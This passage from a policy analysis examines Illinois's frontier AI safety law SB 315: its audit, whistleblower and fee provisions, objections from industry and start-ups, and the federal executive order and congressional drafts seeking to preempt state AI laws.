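Illinois legislators took most of the framework and whistleblower rules from California. The short deadline for incidents, the registration system and the higher fines for repeat violations follow New York. Only the audit requirement is new. Latham & Watkins found "no analog in California or New York law" for it, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also calls it unique to Illinois. Dougherty reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but this is probably a mistake.

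Illinois's late date for the framework hardly matters because the laws overlap so much. A large developer that serves customers in California has needed a framework since January 2026. In January 2027, a company that already complies in the other two states will mainly face another registration, another fee and another set of officials to notify. The first substantial new cost will be the audit, a year later.

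The difference in whistleblower rules matters more. Both states protect similar groups of safety employees, but Illinois also added the AI law to its general Whistleblower Act, so an accountant or a receptionist who reports a violation in good faith is also protected.

### What an auditor can judge

The audit drew more objections than any other part of the bill. TechNet's Ninia Linero told the Executive Committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Pensyl had raised the lack of certified AI auditors at the April hearings. Schweikert reported that Didech replied that the House working group had found "small boutique firms" and large international accounting firms that could do the work.

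Didech addressed whether auditors would be available, but Linero was asking what they would measure against. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. Accountants have general standards for checking whether a company follows written rules, which they use in areas such as data security. Those standards cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how to decide whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was adequate.

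How much this matters depends on how specific the developer's framework is. If the developer promises that an outside team will test each model for two weeks before release, an auditor can check the contract and the dates. If it promises "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to decide what that means, and Linero is right that two auditors could disagree. HB 4705 would have required the auditor to point out any part of the plan too vague to check. SB 315 doesn't expressly require this, so a developer has some reason to be vague.

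The confidentiality rules are a similar compromise. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read the documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions address the industry's fear about trade secrets, but they will make it harder for auditors to check a complicated claim or defend a critical finding later.

Wisor, who helped shape the bill, has a more basic criticism. The audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, and a company could do everything it promised and still release something dangerous. For example, a framework might say that the developer will run one test for help with biological weapons, record the score and proceed with the release. A developer that ran the test, recorded an alarming score and released the model would have complied. The act gives nobody the job of deciding whether models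 are safe, though the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* could give readers the impression that auditors will do so.

The best reply is that the framework is public. Researchers, journalists and customers can read it, compare it with competitors' frameworks and object if it is weak, and the audit gives them some assurance that the company follows it. But the state cannot order the company to improve a poor framework, so public scrutiny works only if someone outside the company has the expertise and influence to make it do so.

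Wisor still called the law "a huge step forward," but wants outside experts to judge the risks themselves and whether a model is ready for release. The Massachusetts proposal that OpenAI and Google opposed in September would have moved in that direction. Their opposition suggests that Illinois negotiators would have struggled to include such a rule and keep OpenAI's support.

Jonathan Iwry, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, thought legislators had settled for what was politically achievable. He told Schweikert that the requirements were modest for technology whose makers seem unable to predict or control it reliably. He worried that the requirements would "get locked in as the long-term norm". The companies' wish for matching laws in every state makes that more likely, since it gives each new state a reason to copy the existing template rather than improve on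 it. Illinois's audit is slight evidence against this, because legislators there added it to the template and OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it.

### Whether the law favors large companies

Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. This is wrong about the act's first years. A company with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need an audit, and a start-up with few lawyers is very unlikely to reach that level.

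Kudon's other arguments are better. He said that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. The act doesn't raise the threshold automatically, and the attorney general can't revise it, so more companies will cross it over time. He also feared that the definition of a frontier developer would cover small companies that build on open models. The Senate made that harder to rule out when it deleted the two sentences on modified models.

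Even then, the small company would only have to publish a short description of its model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers. The burden would be heavier for a company that has just crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic, which took part in the talks that produced the bill, already have safety teams and published frameworks. A newer competitor with $520 million in revenue would have to build much of that from nothing while trying to catch up with them.

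The fees could add to the disadvantage. Each large developer pays a "pro rata share" of the state's costs, but the act doesn't specify whether the agency should divide them by revenue or equally among the companies. If the law cost $2 million a year to run and ten companies split that equally, each would pay $200,000. That is about 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $600 million and 0.001% for one that earns $20 billion, a small expense for both. The audit is likely to cost more, but no public estimate of its price seems to have come up in the debate.

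The law therefore seems to suit the largest companies better than those just above the threshold. The case that it protects them from start-ups is weaker, because start-ups escape nearly all of its costs. Another problem with a revenue threshold is that a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could build a model as dangerous as OpenAI's without publishing a framework or hiring an auditor.

Kudon also complained that the audit requirement broke an understanding that three states would follow "the same framework" in the first year of these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay for the audit, but both endorsed the bill.

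### Preparations for January

The emergency management agency must do most of the immediate work. Before large developers can register, it has to prescribe a form, estimate what the law will cost to run and calculate each company's share. It also has to consult the attorney general and set up two systems, one for developers and the public to report incidents and a secure one for developers to submit summaries of internal risks. Whistleblowers can use a hotline that the attorney general already runs for workplace complaints.

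It is unclear how much of this the agency had ready by early December 2026, less than a month before the first duties begin. Illinois employers had already seen the state's AI hiring law take effect without the rules that were supposed to explain it. The safety act depends less on such rules because developers can work out from its text what to put in a transparency report or an incident report, although they cannot calculate their own fees.

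Auditors have another year to prepare. The act doesn't create a license for them or give the agency express power to set audit standards, so the accounting firms and specialists that Didech mentioned will have to develop a method with their first clients. Developers will choose their own auditors, subject to the rules on competence and independence. They also have an incentive to settle the wording of their frameworks before the end of 2027, because after that auditors will check whether they follow them.

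The California law has already forced the largest developers to do much of the preparation. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the Illinois duties as taking effect in two stages, and the first consists mostly of things these companies do elsewhere. Registration is the main exception for any company that has not yet had to register in New York, whose law takes effect on the same day. A privately held developer may need time to trace everyone who has owned 5% of it in the past five years. If the state's form is late, the company is unlikely to be fined for the delay, because the agency must hold a hearing before imposing the daily fine.

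## Federal opposition to state AI laws, and how Illinois answered

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to The Center Square's *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker ‘totally unreasonable’* (2025), he said at the signing that companies seeking approval should have to come to "one source" rather than to states such as Illinois, whose governor he called "a totally unreasonable person".

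The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes three objections to state laws. The first is that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The second is that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and the order gives a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. The third is that some laws regulate business outside the state that passed them. Trump wanted Congress to replace conflicting state laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until it did, federal agencies were to act against the state laws they found most onerous.

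### What the order directs agencies to do

| Who | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and refer some to the task force | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for certain broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
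| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start deciding whether to adopt a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| Two White House advisers | Draft a national AI law for Congress | No deadline |

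The Commerce Department has to list any state law that makes models alter truthful outputs or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 315 is largely a disclosure law, so officials who wanted to list it could cite the second ground.

The broadband money comes from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet access. The order applies to the "non-deployment" part, about $21 billion, which states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. The order also requires every federal agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. Under such conditions, a state that already had an offending AI law could get a grant only by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period.

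The order exempts three kinds of state law from the draft law for Congress: child safety protections, rules on data centers and other AI infrastructure, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI. Among the Illinois measures, that would cover HB 5511, on children's online safety, and probably the POWER Act, on data centers. SB 315 and the hiring law fit none of the three. The exemptions apply only to the draft law. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) points out that the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and that agencies could still withhold grants because of one.

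An earlier draft of the order leaked in November. According to Bullock, it singled out California's law on advanced models and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". Neither passage appears in the signed version. He thought their removal made a federal attack on such laws less certain, though still probable.

### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him, not a statute, and Bullock notes that this one does not purport to override state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so opponents of an Illinois statute need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation, or a court ruling that the statute violates the Constitution.

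Congress can block state laws most directly, by forbidding states to regulate a subject. Even without an explicit ban, a court can set aside a state law that nobody could obey without breaking a federal one, or that obstructs Congress's aims.

A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject. This is a serious problem for the FCC because it regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, studied the idea of the FCC preempting state AI laws and called it "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Crowell & Moring also doubted that an FCC standard would survive in court unless Congress clearly authorized it. The FTC is in a better position because it polices deception by most kinds of business, but Bullock found no case in which it had used that power to override a state civil rights or consumer protection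 law.

The Constitution also limits what states can do to interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Bullock reads the decision to mean that a state law generally stands unless it deliberately favors local businesses. Opponents of state AI laws rely instead on a 1970 case about an Arizona rule requiring melons grown in the state to be packed there. The court said then that a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

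The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that New York's law on advanced models would fail this test because it is unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock responds that New York's legislators disagree, and that judges rarely overrule that kind of policy judgment. He expects state safety laws to survive. A law that burdened outside developers and exempted local ones would be much easier to challenge.

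The other constitutional limit is the First Amendment, which restricts a government's power to make companies say things. It matters most for laws that require disclosure, which include much of what Illinois has passed or proposed.

### Missed deadlines and the threat to broadband money

Pritzker's office called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*. In March, S&P Global carried a prediction that Illinois's biometric privacy law and Colorado's AI law were among the administration's most likely targets. The biometric law would be an odd choice, since legislators wrote it in 2008 without AI in mind, but lawsuits under it have cost technology companies a great deal.

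The agencies were slow. On 6 March the office running the broadband program postponed its guidance on which states would lose money, saying it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). By late April the FTC's statement was also overdue, and the FCC and Commerce did not respond to questions from Axios for *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Commerce's delay also held up the FCC, whose deadline depends on when the list is published.

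Even so, legislators in Louisiana halted AI bills after the White House threatened the state's broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. Bullock had expected the order's funding provisions to influence states more than its lawsuits would. A poor state with many rural residents needs the money, while a richer one can do without it or afford a long court case. Politicians in heavily Democratic states also have more to gain from a fight with Trump.

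It is uncertain whether Illinois would win such a case. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make states help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. Illinois could similarly argue that Congress created the broadband program to connect homes and never authorized officials to use it against AI laws. But the broadband statute makes the office's decisions unusually hard to challenge, and in most suits a state would have to show corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state that won might still wait years for its money.

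Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that in September the office directed some of the $21 billion toward homes and businesses still without service, and said it would not issue more guidance on the rest right away. Illinois legislators therefore passed SB 315, and Pritzker signed it, without knowing whether it would cost the state anything.

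### Bills in Congress, a voluntary regime and a lawsuit in Minnesota

In summer 2025, senators removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The next serious attempt to block such laws came on 4 June 2026, a week after the Illinois House passed SB 315. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

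In return, the draft would have set federal rules requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, compared with the one a year that Illinois requires. But labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a party split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

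Meanwhile, by early July Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary regime for frontier models, Crowell & Moring reported. The order let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power would bring a model under the regime. In September Trump signed another order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". He also announced a nonbinding accord with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities, hire independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the results, according to WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026).

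A voluntary pledge cannot override SB 315, because a company can both keep the pledge and obey the state law. In a 2000 case about car airbags, the Supreme Court held that a deliberate federal decision to give companies a choice can displace a stricter state rule, but that choice was part of a regulation Congress had authorized. The accord also weakens the complaint that Illinois's audit is inconsistent with national policy, since the White House has now asked the same companies to hire auditors.

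The FTC proposed its policy statement in July, almost four months late. The agency argues that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts an AI system's answers for ideological reasons, and that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already revised its law (Arnold & Porter, 2026). EFF (2026), a digital rights group, replied that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place, and that the policy would make the agency a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough.

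Illinois's hiring law, HB 3773, is the state's closest match to Colorado's law and prohibits even unintentional discrimination. An employer might have to adjust résumé-screening software that rejects too many applicants of one race, and the FTC could call the adjustment a distortion. This argument against Illinois would be weak, because federal civil rights law already restricts hiring practices that affect groups unequally without justification. Bullock made a similar point about Colorado's original law, which covered only discrimination that was already unlawful.

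In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting Elon Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit against Minnesota, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). xAI had sued over the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Illinois takes a different approach, letting victims sue people who spread such images. The case still matters to Illinois because it shows that the department will support a developer in court and that at least one large developer is willing to sue a state.

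Senate negotiators had their own draft by mid-September. It would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Ten days later, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when Democrats won control of it in November. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

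The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November, but its announced purpose is to police the misuse of AI, not to challenge state laws. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and links the department to the White House, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). As of early December, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued Illinois over an AI law, nor does the Commerce Department appear to have included an Illinois AI law on a published list.

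### Could safety reports and chatbot notices survive?

SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and what they find when they assess a new model. SB 317, which is still in a House committee, would require a business to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Both bills call for disclosure, but SB 315 is more exposed to a federal challenge.

The largest threat to SB 315 is Congress. The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and SB 315 fits that description well. SB 317 and the ban on surveillance pricing would probably have stayed in force because neither regulates how models are built. SB 317 covers businesses that use chatbots, such as shops and airlines, and the pricing ban covers how sellers use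 data.

An FCC reporting standard would also target laws like SB 315, if the FCC had the power to adopt one. The FTC's theory fits neither measure. SB 315 doesn't dictate what a developer's model should say. SB 317 does add a sentence to the conversation, but the sentence is true and keeps customers from being misled, which is what the FTC Act is for.

The free speech question is harder to settle. Under a 1985 Supreme Court test, a state can generally require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells if the requirement serves a purpose such as preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. A notice such as "You are chatting with an automated system" easily passes, as do the model's release date and languages, which SB 315 requires in every transparency report.

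The risk summaries are harder to defend because they contain judgments. In 2024 a federal appeals court on the West Coast blocked parts of two California laws on similar grounds. One required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and disinformation, and the other required websites to assess whether they might expose children to harmful material. A developer could argue that the chance of a model helping to kill more than 50 people is just as disputed, and that Illinois is forcing developers to take a position on it.

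Illinois would have good replies. The California laws were about speech that some people find harmful, while SB 315 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are closer to the physical dangers of an ordinary product. Developers also write their own frameworks and can say they think a risk is small. The West Coast decisions do not bind federal courts in Illinois. SB 315 would probably survive, but that is much less certain than it would be for a requirement to post a one-line notice.

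The commerce argument is weak against both measures because neither favors Illinois companies, but it is slightly stronger against SB 315. A national retailer could show its chatbot notice only to Illinois customers, while a developer can't easily run one safety program for Illinois and another for Ohio. A judge who weighed burdens against benefits would therefore find that SB 315 puts a larger burden on out-of-state business but also has a larger possible benefit, because it is meant to prevent disasters.

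OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, so they would look foolish suing over it. A challenge is more likely to come from another developer or the Justice Department.

### The case for a single national rule

There are better reasons to want one national rule for frontier models than the cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws, which is mostly what the industry complains about. A model is the same product in every state, and the worst things it could do, such as helping someone release a pathogen, would also harm people outside Illinois. The federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that can test a model against classified knowledge, while the Illinois emergency management agency has nothing comparable.

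Another objection to letting a few states decide is that it is undemocratic, because people in the other 47 states had no vote. Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, warned in a letter that New York's law makes the state a "de facto national regulator". Illinois legislators can't easily deny this, because they presented their own bill as part of a national standard. Supporters of SB 315 might take the objection more seriously if Texas used its large market to decide what chatbots everywhere could say about abortion.

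The three states' laws are similar now, but they may not stay that way. S&P Global reported that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. California already gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. If 20 states each chose their own deadline and reporting form, engineers could spend the first days of an emergency on paperwork. Megan Stokes of CCIA, the trade group, told Capitol News Illinois that she also worried about conflicting laws on chatbots and on AI in education and therapy, which many more companies would have to follow.

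A national law could also protect people better. The U.S. Senate's September draft would have let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model, a power that SB 315 gives to nobody. The draft would also have protected people in states that never pass an AI law. Even Didech, the House member who had proposed AI audits since 2025, said he would prefer strong federal rules on catastrophic risk to 50 different state laws.

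These are strong arguments for passing a federal law, but much weaker ones for blocking state laws before one exists, as the executive order tries to do. Under the order, the task force could sue a state immediately, but there would be no national standard unless Congress agreed on one. The June draft was fairer because it paired a freeze on state laws with audits and disclosure rules. A freeze in exchange for a voluntary accord would leave the public with unenforceable promises.

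### How Illinois answered

Illinois senators had heard the advice to wait and rejected it. "From our observation, not much is happening at all in Washington", Cunningham told Schweikert in May. Asked about the threats to federal funding, he said, "We're going to do the right thing regardless". Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* described the final vote on SB 315, held two weeks later, as defying the administration's warning to states to stand down.

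SB 315's negotiators made one concession to the idea of a national rule, a clause that lets developers follow a designated federal standard instead if it requires equivalent outside audits. The September accord would probably not qualify, because it only asks companies to hire auditors. A federal law with audits twice a year, like the one in the June draft, might qualify.

The clause also helps Illinois in court, because a developer that can satisfy the state by following a federal standard would struggle to argue that it cannot obey both state and federal law. Unlike preemption, which gives the state no say, the clause lets Illinois decide which standards are good enough.

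Pritzker has since asked for federal rules. In September he said on ABC's "This Week" that AI was dangerous "on the level of nuclear weapons" (ABC News, *Gov. Pritzker*, 2026). In November he published a 200-point agenda for the new Democratic Congress. In it he calls for lasting federal privacy laws, federal requirements for assessing, testing and monitoring AI risks, and a rule requiring data centers to use energy and water efficiently.

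Some of this goes beyond what Illinois has passed. SB 315 sets no minimum standard for a developer's tests, and the state's bills on data privacy and data centers were stalled when he published the agenda.

Pritzker also said that federal action should build on state laws, not override them. In other words, he wants a national minimum that states can exceed, as they can with the minimum wage. That would protect people in states without AI laws, but companies would still face different rules, because Illinois could keep its yearly audit and another state could add something stricter. The industry wants a federal law mainly to end such additions. Any federal law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.
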